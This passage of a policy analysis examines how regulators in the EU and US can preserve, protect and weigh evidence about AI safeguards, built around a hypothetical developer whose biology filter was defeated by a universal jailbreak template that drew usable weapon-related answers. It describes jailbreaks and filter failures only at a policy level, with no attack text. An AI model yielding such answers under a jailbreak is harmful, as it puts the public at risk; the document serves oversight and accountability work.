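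New York's RAISE Act had a better rule when it first passed. It required developers to keep information on specific tests and their results for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendment seems to have removed this duty.

The FRONTIER bill comes closest to covering raw evidence. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, both the developer and its licensed verifier would have to keep the verifier's assessment and the materials supporting it. If those materials included raw results and log extracts, two organisations would hold them. But the bill wouldn't require anyone to keep evidence the verifier never asked for. For compliance audits, only the report would have to be kept, for as long as "a frontier model of such developer" is deployed, plus five years. Read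 literally, that phrase covers any of the developer's models, so a company that always has one on the market could never delete an audit report.

### Deleting records while a fine is still possible

The European Commission's 2026 procedural regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, the day it stops. Any step in the Commission's investigation restarts the five years, including a request for information, a request for access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings. Even with restarts, the Commission loses the power to fine after ten years, not counting any time its decision is before the EU's Court of Justice.

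Suppose a serious incident in October 2026 reveals that one of Pellworth's safeguards is inadequate. Pellworth records the incident that month but keeps using the safeguard until October 2028.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | Release; the ten-year period for descriptions starts |
| October 2026 | Pellworth records the incident; the five-year period for that record starts |
| October 2028 | The conduct ends; the Commission's five years start |
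| October 2031 | Pellworth may delete the incident record |
| October 2033 | Last chance for a fine if the Commission has taken no step |
| September 2036 | Pellworth may delete the descriptions of its tests and safeguards |
| October 2038 | Last chance for a fine if the Commission has restarted the period, apart from time in court |

For two years, from October 2031 to October 2033, the Commission could fine Pellworth even though Pellworth had lawfully deleted the incident record. If an official sent one request for information in September 2033, this period would grow to almost seven years. Two years of court proceedings over a decision would move the final limit to October 2040, which could matter if the court annulled the decision and the Commission wanted to correct it. Losing the record could also hurt Pellworth, because it might have shown that Pellworth responded well.

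The gap grows with the length of the infringement, because the retention period starts when Pellworth records the incident and the limitation period starts only when the conduct ends. Pellworth's breach was brief. It missed its 48-hour deadline on 30 September and repaired the filter on 9 October, so a record kept for five years would last almost as long as the power to fine, unless the Commission restarted the limitation period.

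The Code could close most of the gap by requiring developers to keep incident records until five years after they withdraw the model, as New York's original rule did for test results. An infringement that consists of selling a model with weak safeguards ends, at the latest, when the developer stops selling it. To cover restarts of the limitation period, a developer would also have to keep everything relevant from the Commission's first request until the case closes. It might not know about every restart, because the regulation's list of steps is open-ended and could include a question to a rival such as Tarnbrook. But it would be unreasonable to expect a developer that has received no request to keep its records for ten years in case the period has restarted.

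### The order to keep documents about Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* (2026). The order extended one from 2025 about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*.

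When the European Commission ordered X to keep all documents relating to Grok, it had not yet opened an investigation of Grok. The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* calls the order a preventive measure. The formal investigation began 18 days later under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One question is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

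Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, so those reports would not have answered that question. Investigators therefore need internal documents, which X might have been free to delete without the preservation order. The order is due to expire on 31 December, and no extension appears to be public. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the outcome as still undecided. A preservation order that lasted until the case closed would avoid this problem.

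The AI Office may not be able to do the same for Pellworth. The 2026 procedural regulation doesn't mention preservation orders. The Commission could try to impose one as an interim measure, since the regulation's wording doesn't limit what those measures can be. But interim measures require a provisional finding of infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The danger that Pellworth will delete its logs next week doesn't obviously qualify. The office would do better to request the logs as soon as it learns of the jailbreak, because Pellworth could not then delete them and still give a complete answer.

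### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI models, and other publishers have joined the case. The publishers want ChatGPT's logs because the answers could show how the chatbot uses their work. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep all of its logs. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete, and OpenAI objected, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

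On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion. OpenAI had not yet said whether it would do this without an order. It already kept most ordinary conversations by default. The order added conversations that users deleted, temporary chats, and the outputs that paying customers got through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI had previously kept the temporary chats and programming interface outputs for 30 days, according to the blogger Simon Willison. Companies can change their retention periods at any time, so a regulator should ask for the retention schedule that applied in the month of the dispute, with separate entries for flagged and unflagged conversations.

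Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) recounts that Wang refused within days to reconsider the order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned one could infer that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The inference is even stronger for biological weapons, because someone who has just obtained a dangerous answer has good reason to delete it. If deletion by users is immediate and final, the conversations a regulator most needs may be the first to be lost.

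OpenAI had to keep saving new logs for about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to, ended that duty on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, wherever the users were. The agreement did not change the ordinary US rule on electronic evidence, which applies to material that a party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit.

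The agreement doesn't explain the European exception, but privacy law is the likely reason. A similar exception in a US case against Pellworth would let the company delete European users' logs, so the AI Office can't assume that an American preservation order will protect its evidence.

The logs OpenAI kept have become important evidence. In January 2026 Stein ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised logs (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). In March Wang added 88 million more, from before OpenAI introduced a filter that stops the model from reproducing protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

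The two sides still disagree about what is missing. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it could search its logs and training data for the publishers' content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. Wang told the parties to propose a schedule for their arguments, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026).

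### What to keep, and for how long

Privacy is a weak reason to delete most of the evidence about Pellworth's safeguards, because the August results, the version history and the saved filters contain hardly any personal data beyond the names of staff and contractors. These records also contain working attacks and dangerous answers, so Pellworth should encrypt them and keep them offline. It should keep the model and software each saved filter ran with, so that the filter can still be run in 2033. The saved model's weights would be valuable to a thief, but Pellworth has to protect the weights of its current models anyway.

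Conversations are harder to justify keeping because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets. If a thief has a 1 percent chance of breaking into the archive each year, the chance of a break-in over ten years is almost 10 percent. Assuming steady use, a thief could also take about 120 times as many conversations from a company that keeps them for ten years as from one that keeps them for 30 days.

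Storage is cheap. Pellworth has about a million biology conversations a month, and at 20 kilobytes each, a year of them takes up 240 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Guarding the archive, searching it and answering users who want to know what it holds about them cost more. Keeping the data also carries a legal risk if the basis for doing so is unclear. The GDPR makes exceptions for data that a company needs for legal claims or that EU or national law requires it to keep. But the Code is voluntary, and other EU law takes precedence over its five-year rule for incidents. Developers would have a clearer legal basis for keeping attack logs if a statute required it.

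Several methods would preserve some of the evidence with less personal data:

- **Fingerprints.** Pellworth could delete a conversation and keep its fingerprint. If the researchers later produced their own transcript, the office could check that it was genuine. But this works only if somebody else kept a copy of the text. Fingerprints can also reveal short messages to anyone who guesses the wording, unless Pellworth adds a secret random number to each text first.
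- **Random samples.** A 1 percent sample would keep 10,000 biology conversations a month, enough to estimate how often the filters fail if failures are fairly common. It is poor at preserving a particular attack. If 40 conversations in September used the template, there is a 67 percent chance that the sample would include none of them.
- **Selection by score.** Pellworth could keep every conversation in which either filter's score passed a low mark, such as 0.2. This would have saved the stranger's conversation, which scored 0.22 and 0.68. Pellworth should add a random sample of the rest, in case a disguise gets past both filters.
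- **Removing names.** Replacing each account name with a code protects users somewhat, provided the code stays the same across conversations. Otherwise investigators can't see that one person asked twenty related questions. In the OpenAI case, the publishers allege that altered conversation identifiers and billions of redactions made the logs hard to search, according to a summary of court filings in Particle's *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*.
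- **Separately held copies.** An outside body could store an encrypted copy, so that Pellworth could not destroy the only one. If Pellworth held the only key, it could still make the copy useless by deleting the key, so others should hold copies or shares of it. Who may then read the material is a separate question.

Under a reasonable schedule, Pellworth would keep its raw test results, version history, saved filters and confirmed attacks until five years after it withdrew the model, and longer if the Commission opened a case. It would keep conversations selected by score, plus a random sample, for perhaps 90 days and delete other conversations on its usual schedule. The 90 days are a guess, and the right number depends on how long jailbreaks circulate before a developer hears about them, which regulators could estimate from past cases.

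The schedule also needs an automatic hold. When a developer confirms a universal jailbreak, it should stop deleting relevant conversations that same day, without waiting for a regulator. If Pellworth had done this on 28 September, it would have saved every conversation since launch that its users hadn't already deleted, even with its 30-day limit. If the researchers had reported the template a month later, Pellworth would have deleted the September conversations by then. Pellworth would also have to warn its users in advance that a hold can delay deletion, because someone who presses "delete" reasonably expects the conversation to disappear.

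## Protecting confidential material while letting the evidence be tested

Suppose Pellworth has kept the stranger's conversation of 20 September and given it to the AI Office. Pellworth's lawyers want to dispute what it shows, and the university researchers want to read it. The log entry contains several kinds of confidential material. The jailbreak template could help other people get past the filter, and the answer is a usable step towards a weapon. The account holder has a right to privacy and may only have been curious. A competitor could use the filter scores to learn a little about how Pellworth tunes its safeguards.

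### Who could misuse what

Stamping the whole entry "confidential" would treat these secrets alike, but each is dangerous in different hands.

| Material | Who could misuse it | Protection that fits | When secrecy can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as filter designs and rivals' test data | Competitors | Readers who don't work for a competitor | When the design is obsolete |
| Attack details, such as jailbreak templates | Anyone with an account | Few readers, no copies | When every affected developer has repaired its filter |
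| Dangerous scientific answers | People who want a weapon | A grade in place of the text, and a few qualified readers | Possibly never |
| Users' personal data | Anyone with an interest in the user | Codes in place of names | After deletion |
| Classified information | Hostile governments and armed groups | Readers with security clearance | When the government declassifies it |

Pellworth's trade secrets are well protected if the lawyers who see them promise to tell its rivals nothing. But that promise is a poor reason to give the lawyers the dangerous answer, because they don't need it to argue the case and each copy adds to the risk of a leak. They can work from the answer's grade ("usable step") while a biologist on each side reads the original.

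Withholding the template from competitors would be a mistake, because Tarnbrook should test its own filter against it as soon as possible and Pellworth loses little if Tarnbrook does. Personal data is usually the easiest material to protect, since neither side's argument depends on the user's name. But people also identify themselves in what they type, so somebody has to read a conversation before releasing it.

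Classified evidence may never reach the AI Office. If a US agency broke Pellworth's filter in a classified exercise, Pellworth might not be free to tell anyone. *Article 78* of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but a US agency could still refuse to share it. The office could at least ask for an unclassified statement of which version the agency attacked, when, and whether the attack succeeded.

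### Can a developer keep secrets from the regulator?

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets (including source code), investigations, legal proceedings, public and national security, and classified information. The Commission may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and use its powers. It must also keep the data secure and delete what it no longer needs.

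Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argued that this favours companies because regulators have to prove strict necessity, while a company can stall them just by asserting a trade secret. The worry about delay is reasonable, but Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and doesn't give companies a right to withhold them. Pellworth's best argument would be narrower, for example that the office doesn't strictly need all 3,500 test outputs when a sample would do. The office can answer that by recording, before it asks, why it needs each category of material.

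The EU's Court of Justice has also held that a company cannot settle a dispute over disclosure just by claiming trade secrecy. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a person wanted an explanation of an automated credit score, and the company that produced it claimed trade secrecy. The court ruled that a supervisory authority or a court must weigh the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy, case by case.

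The ruling concerned data protection, but in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) argue that its reasoning also applies to AI. They want providers to justify secrecy and a public authority to decide, recording reasons that a court can review. They are writing about the public summary of training data that the Act requires. The argument is easier to make for safeguard evidence, because that evidence goes first to a regulator with its own duty of secrecy rather than to the public.

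### The EU procedure, step by step

The European Commission's 2026 procedural regulation already works much as Margoni and King propose. Suppose the Commission has opened proceedings against Pellworth and obtained raw test results from Tarnbrook for comparison.

1. The Commission can require Tarnbrook to mark the passages it considers secret and to name the people or companies they concern.
2. It can set a deadline for Tarnbrook to justify each claim, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe what each redaction covers. If Tarnbrook doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
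3. If the Commission thinks a passage isn't secret, or that an overriding interest favours disclosure, it tells Tarnbrook, which has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision and disclose the passage, at least a week after notifying Tarnbrook.
4. Once Pellworth has received the preliminary findings, and not before, it can ask to see the file. It gets every document that the findings mention, with the secrets redacted.
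5. Lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside Pellworth, whose names the Commission has received in advance, normally get the whole file without redactions. They may not pass the contents to Pellworth. The Commission can send them documents electronically or make them read at its premises.
6. Within a week of getting access, these outsiders can ask the Commission to give Pellworth a redacted version of another document, or to admit another named person. The Commission may agree only exceptionally, when Pellworth can't defend itself properly otherwise.

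The right of access doesn't cover the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. The Commission can also provide redacted documents instead of following the fifth step, to avoid disproportionate delay or paperwork. Pellworth may use what it receives only in this case and related proceedings under the AI Act, so it couldn't quote Tarnbrook's failure rate in an advertisement.

The arrangement lets Pellworth defend itself. Its outside expert could find, and say in the reply, that Tarnbrook's scorer ignored partial answers, which would undermine the comparison with Pellworth's 2 percent. But she couldn't show the transcripts to Pellworth's filter engineers, who might spot something she had missed. A week is also a short time to read a large file and work out who else needs to see it.

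If an outside expert joins Pellworth or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years of its end, both the expert and Pellworth must tell the Commission. The expert must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents and will keep the contents secret. The rule allows the expert to take the job, even though they will still remember what they read. This is a bigger concern with filter specialists than with lawyers, because developers are the specialists' obvious employers.

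In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold all or part of a document even from the named outsiders. It must first find that the harm disclosure would do to the submitter outweighs the document's importance to Pellworth's right to be heard. This test suits trade secrets but doesn't work well for dangerous science, because it considers only harm to the submitter. If one of Tarnbrook's transcripts contained a workable procedure for growing a pathogen, a leak would embarrass Tarnbrook, but it could do far more harm to the public.

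The Commission can rely on Article 78's protection of public security or require people to read the transcript at its premises. It would still be better for the test to include harm to the public. If the Commission did withhold the transcript, it should not base a finding on it, because Pellworth would have a good argument in court that nobody on its side could answer the evidence.

The regulation treats a digital document as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". Raw results from a test of hacking safeguards may well contain working malware, so a developer in such a dispute should first agree on a safe way to deliver them.

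### What the challengers may see

Only the company that received the preliminary findings has a right to see the file. The researchers who found the jailbreak may send the Commission whatever they like, but the regulation doesn't entitle them to read Pellworth's answer or comment on it.

A company that builds products on Pellworth 4 has slightly stronger rights if its formal complaint led to the proceedings. The Commission must then let it express its views before closing the case without a decision on a fine. But it gets no access to the file, so if it opposed closing the case, it would have to argue without having read the evidence.

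The researchers should also be careful about what they submit, because anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for the proceedings agrees that the accused company may get access to them under these rules. If the researchers send the Commission a second template that they haven't reported to Pellworth, for example, Pellworth's outside experts may eventually read it. That would do little harm, since Pellworth ought to know about the flaw, but the researchers should ask the Commission to test the template before anyone discloses it.

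Evidence is stronger when a challenger has examined it and failed to discredit it than when the challenger can't examine it. This is partly because the researchers know how their template works, so they might recognise a reworded version in Pellworth's log that Pellworth's reviewers had marked as harmless.

The procedure also favours Pellworth, even if everyone does their job honestly. Suppose the file contains twenty mistakes, ten that make Pellworth look better than it should and ten that make it look worse. Commission staff find half of each. Pellworth's experts then find four of the five remaining mistakes that hurt their client, and have no reason to mention any that help it. That leaves five mistakes in Pellworth's favour and one against it.

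Defenders of the present rules point out that Pellworth has a stronger claim to see the file than the researchers do, because it faces a fine and they don't. That is why Pellworth must have access, but someone else still has to look for the mistakes in Pellworth's favour, and this argument leaves open who that will be.

Secrecy also reduces the risk of leaks. If each reader has a 1 percent chance of leaking the template, the chance that at least one of fifty readers leaks it is about 40 percent. Rivals such as Tarnbrook would probably be less willing to volunteer data if university groups could read it. Brundage and colleagues add that openness alone can't produce well-founded trust, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to publish redacted reports, with the full versions going to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

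The Commission and its appointed experts can challenge the evidence themselves, including by re-running tests, and they may be more skilled than the researchers. But they have many cases, and none of them has the specific job of assuming that Pellworth is wrong and looking for proof.

So the researchers may not need to see the file, but someone with their motivation does. British courts use a similar arrangement in some national security cases, where a security-cleared "special advocate" sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded side. Gauci suggests another model, the confidentiality rings used in competition cases, where a court lets a limited group read sensitive documents. The Commission couldn't just add the researchers to such a ring, because the regulation forbids disclosing confidential material except in the ways it sets out. The Commission would have to amend the regulation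 or appoint the researchers as experts, and Pellworth would certainly object to its accusers being appointed.

The Commission already has a cheaper option. It could invite the researchers to propose tests, have its own experts run them, and tell the researchers only the totals. For example, the researchers might submit twenty rewordings of their template and learn only that six still work on build 4.1. If nobody has challenged the evidence in any of these ways, the Commission should put less weight on evidence that favours Pellworth and that only Pellworth could have produced.

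### Redaction in California, New York and Congress

In the United States, the argument is mostly about what a developer may redact before publishing a document. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, as DWT summarises it, have nearly identical redaction rules. The U.S. House's July text of the FRONTIER bill has one rule for a developer's own reports and compliance audits, and a stricter one for licensed verifiers' reports.

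| | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER bill, developer's reports and audits | FRONTIER bill, verifiers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Much the same, plus personal information |
| Limit | Only what is necessary | No express test of necessity | Only what is "reasonably necessary" |
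| Explanation | Nature of the redaction and reason for it, as far as secrecy allows | Nature and reason | Nature and reason |
| Who gets the full text | Nobody automatically | Federal regulator | Federal regulator and US attorney general |
| Special review of disputed redactions | None in SB 53; DWT mentions none in New York | None | Yes, within 30 days |

The addition of "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worrying because the phrase could describe every safeguard Pellworth has. In a dispute about filters, Pellworth could redact everything about them on a ground the bill expressly allows. In California, it might reach the same result by calling the filters trade secrets, but it would need to show that the redaction was necessary.

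The bill partly makes up for this by giving officials the full text, but two of its clauses conflict. One requires a developer to send the federal regulator an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts, while another gives the regulator access to the compliance audit only in redacted form. Congress should resolve the conflict before anyone relies on these provisions.

The regulator, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can request a review if they think a redaction in a verifier's report goes too far. The regulator then has 30 days to decide, and may read the full report in private. The bill doesn't expressly order the developer to restore the missing text, but a developer that redacts too much would be breaking its duty to publish and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The researchers couldn't request a review themselves and would have to persuade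 a state attorney general to do it.

They could not use a freedom-of-information request either, because the bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials held by the regulator, apparently including passages that contain nothing sensitive. Exempting only the properly redacted passages would protect the same secrets. California exempts incident reports, companies' assessments of risk from internal use, and protected reports by employees from its public records law.

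Employees can sometimes make those reports despite a company's confidentiality rules. Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract to stop certain safety staff from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. An engineer at Pellworth who knew about the threshold change of 30 August might qualify for this protection. It wouldn't cover telling the researchers, and it probably doesn't cover the August contractors, since the provision refers to employees.

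The bill gives an accused developer more access to the evidence than the EU rules do. If the government restricts a model in an emergency and the developer asks for a hearing, the government must give the developer all the information it based the order on. The clause doesn't mention outside lawyers or protection for rivals' secrets. If the order relied on Tarnbrook's data, Pellworth's own staff might be able to read it.

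### Reading rooms

In a supervised reading room, people can examine documents without taking copies away. The Commission can use its own premises for this, and the FRONTIER bill would let a developer require a compliance auditor to read documents at the company's offices. A reading room works well for a file too long to memorise, but less well for a jailbreak template, which may be only a few hundred words long, short enough for an attentive reader to reconstruct later.

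The restrictions can also spoil the analysis. The bill would let developers limit note-taking, but an auditor can't compare 3,500 outputs with a filter log from memory. The room should have a computer with the data and ordinary analysis software, and an official should check any notes before they are taken out. Pellworth shouldn't run the room in its own dispute, because it could see which files people open and learn what they suspect.

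Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI model could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share even this way. But an error in the summary would be hard to catch because readers couldn't see the original.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Secure hardware can go further than a reading room by running a test while hiding the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced such a test of a proprietary Google model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Their main concern was that a model may score well because its developer has trained it on the test questions, even by accident. The same method could stop Pellworth from tuning its filter to a regulator's questions.

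*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that runs in an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose processor contains secret numbers that the manufacturer put there. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside. Each side can build the same software from public source code and check that the fingerprints match before sending anything. The developer then sends the model, and the tester sends the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the totals and shuts down.

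Both sides may also need to hide some of their code. Trask and colleagues allow this if the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. A tester can then be fairly sure that the developer's secret code won't copy the questions.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing nonprofit AVERI ran unreleased questions from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions. OpenMined makes the software that coordinated the test. An earlier trial, run by Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024, used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset), so neither risked exposing confidential information.

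The method reduces the need for trust but doesn't remove it. The chip maker and the company that owns the computers could defeat the protection by working together, and a flaw in the software inside the enclave could leak data. The lowest layers of the chip's software are closed source, so users have to trust the manufacturer. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the testers' protection against Google depended heavily on the chip makers. A regulator should choose a cloud provider with no stake in the result.

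In the Pellworth dispute, an enclave would be most useful for the comparison with rivals. Pellworth and Tarnbrook could each load their September filters and models, and the outside laboratory could load its 50 questions. Neither company would see the questions or the other's filter, and the AI Office would get scores from the same test. But several problems would remain:

- If only totals leave the enclave, nobody can check the grading later. The enclave could also release the answers in encrypted form, with the AI Office holding the key.
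- An enclave that hides the answers suits a fixed list of questions much better than attackers who adapt as they go.
- The office would still need each company's version history to check that it had loaded the filter it was selling in September.
- The staff who monitor accounts can't be loaded into an enclave at all.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that deals with part of the matching problem by publishing signed results in a public registry, where users can check whether the model they are using is one that passed. Looking inside a model is harder than scoring its answers. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the secure hardware is ready for production, but the layer that would let testers study a model's internal signals without extracting its weights still needs to be built and tested.

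### Proving that a document is old

Published fingerprints can also prove a document's age. If Pellworth had published the fingerprint of its 20 August memo the day staff wrote it, it could prove in November that the memo dated from August and that nobody had changed it since. The researchers could have done the same with their template on 12 October. The laboratory could then show that it was running the original template while keeping the template secret.

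The fingerprint doesn't show that the memo is true or that it is the only one. As with test protocols, a company should number its entries and state what each one is, so that it can't publish ten fingerprints and later reveal only the document that helps its case.

Entries in Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws show only a fingerprint and a date until the company has notified the software's maintainers. The company says the date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. That is a sensible way to track its work, but an outsider who wants proof can rely only on the day when somebody outside the company first recorded the fingerprint.

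## Who must prove what, and how strongly

After the AI Office has read every surviving document, run its own tests and heard Pellworth's experts, it may still not know whether rivals' filters do better than Pellworth's. Three legal rules determine what happens then. The burden of producing evidence determines who must put something in the file before an issue needs an answer. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the decision-maker still has doubts at the end. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker has to be. *Proving the offence*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls the two burdens "evidential" and "legal", and notes that a party can meet the evidential one and still lose on the legal one.

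Each rule could change the outcome of the dispute over Pellworth's remark that rivals do no better. Suppose the office tests Pellworth's September filter and Tarnbrook's on the same 500 questions, with no prior view about which is better. Pellworth's lets through 43 usable answers.

| Tarnbrook's result | Chance that Tarnbrook's filter is really better | Pellworth must prove its remark, more likely than not | Office must disprove it, more likely than not | Office must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt |
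|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody runs the test | Unknown | Pellworth loses | Pellworth wins | Pellworth wins |
| 43 usable answers | 50% | Pellworth loses | Pellworth wins | Pellworth wins |
| 38 | About 72% | Pellworth loses | Pellworth loses | Pellworth wins |
| 20 | Over 99% | Pellworth loses | Pellworth loses | Pellworth loses |

The choice of rule affects the outcome in every row except the last. In the first row, the party that has to produce evidence loses if there is no test, so the burden of producing evidence also determines who pays for the test.

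### What EU judges ask of the Commission

The 2026 procedural regulation has no article on the burden of proof, but it preserves the Commission's freedom to use information "necessary to prove an infringement", which implies that the Commission must prove infringements. EU competition law explicitly assigns the burden in recital 5 of *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003*: an authority that alleges an infringement must prove it, and a company that relies on a defence must prove the defence. The EU's courts will probably divide the burden in the same way in AI cases, though none has yet ruled.

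The AI Act shifts part of the burden of proof to any provider of a model with systemic risk that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard. Such a provider must demonstrate that it complies by other adequate means. Pellworth signed the Code, so this requirement doesn't apply to it unless it withdraws.

The European Commission limits a company's reply to preliminary findings to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence, and may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. Pellworth can ask for more time, but it must do so before the deadline and give reasons.

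If the Commission rules against Pellworth, the company can challenge the ruling in court, where the judges will probably apply a test from merger law. The test comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005). The Commission had blocked a packaging company from buying a maker of bottling machines because it feared the buyer would use its power in one market to dominate the neighbouring one. According to Mondaq's summary, the Commission has some discretion in economic assessments, but judges check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it considered all the information it needed, and whether the evidence can support its conclusion.

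If the office found Pellworth's protection inadequate because of the 43 answers, a judge would ask whether the experts had tested the right build, whether their graders agreed with each other, and how 43 can be consistent with the ten in Pellworth's own file, but she wouldn't regrade the answers herself. She would also ask whether the office had considered account monitoring, which might have stopped an attacker whom the filter missed. If the office had ignored monitoring, it could lose the case even if all its figures were right.

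In its 2023 CK Telecoms ruling on a blocked merger of mobile networks, the EU Court of Justice specified how strong the European Commission's proof must be. White & Case's *EU Court of Justice in CK Telecoms sides with the European Commission* reports that the Commission must show that harm to competition is "more likely than not", based on a "cogent and consistent body of evidence". A lower court had required a "strong probability". According to Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), the ruling leaves the Tetra Laval principles intact.

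The court rejected the higher standard because merger control involves predictions. A claim that Pellworth's filters will hold for the next six months is also a prediction, so "more likely than not" seems the right standard for it. Which filter ran on 1 September is a fact about the past, and Pellworth could argue that a fine for past conduct needs firmer proof. *Facts are chiels that winna ding*, an article on European competition cases, suggests fitting the fact-finding process to the situation, from uncontested mergers to severe punishments.

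### Making the company prove it could do no more

British workplace safety law puts far more of the burden of proof on the employer. Employers must protect people from risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40*, an accused employer has to prove that further precautions were "not reasonably practicable".

The prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer owed a duty and exposed someone to a risk. In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the House of Lords held that proving a risk of injury is enough, without identifying specific breaches. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent the risk. A precaution is not reasonably practicable if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate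 to the risk it would remove.

The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) shows the rule in use. A nursing-home resident died after carers bathed her in scalding water. The prosecution said that the bath had the wrong type of safety valve, which was defective and which nobody had serviced. Before the trial, the company and a director argued that the prosecution should have to prove what more they could have done. The court disagreed, relying on *R v Davies*, an earlier case about a man crushed by a reversing digger. The judges in *Davies* had accepted a reversed burden because:

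- the employer chose to work in a regulated field
- the prosecution still has to prove the duty and the risk
- the employer knows the facts of its own defence
- in complicated cases, which may be the most serious, only the employer may have the relevant expertise.

A minister had given a similar reason in Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975). The minister argued that employers have a duty to consider what precautions are practicable, so they will already have done so by the time of a trial.

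This rule would make the adequacy question fairly easy to settle in Pellworth's case. The office would show that the template drew 41 usable answers. Pellworth would have to prove that it couldn't reasonably have done more, even though its engineers had run a stricter threshold until 30 August. It could argue that the stricter setting blocked too many drug researchers, but it would need figures to show that the burden on them was out of all proportion to the risk.

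The HSE advises prosecutors to present evidence of what more the employer could have done without waiting for the defence's case, because they may not get another chance. The same guidance describes section 17, a related rule for employers that depart from an official code of practice. A court treats the departure as a breach unless the employer shows that it met the legal requirement some other way. If EU law had such a rule for the AI Code, a signatory with an unusual safeguard would lose whenever it couldn't prove that the safeguard worked as well as the Code's own measure.

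### Holding the evidence before making the claim

Under American advertising law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects an advertiser to have support for an objective claim before making it. Evidence the advertiser finds later doesn't make up for lacking support at the time.

The FTC applied this to an AI product in 2025. Workado sold a tool meant to distinguish human writing from machine writing. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims*, the company advertised 98 percent accuracy, but independent testing on general-purpose text found 53 percent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz explains that the tool was trained almost entirely on academic material, though Workado had claimed a broad range of training material.

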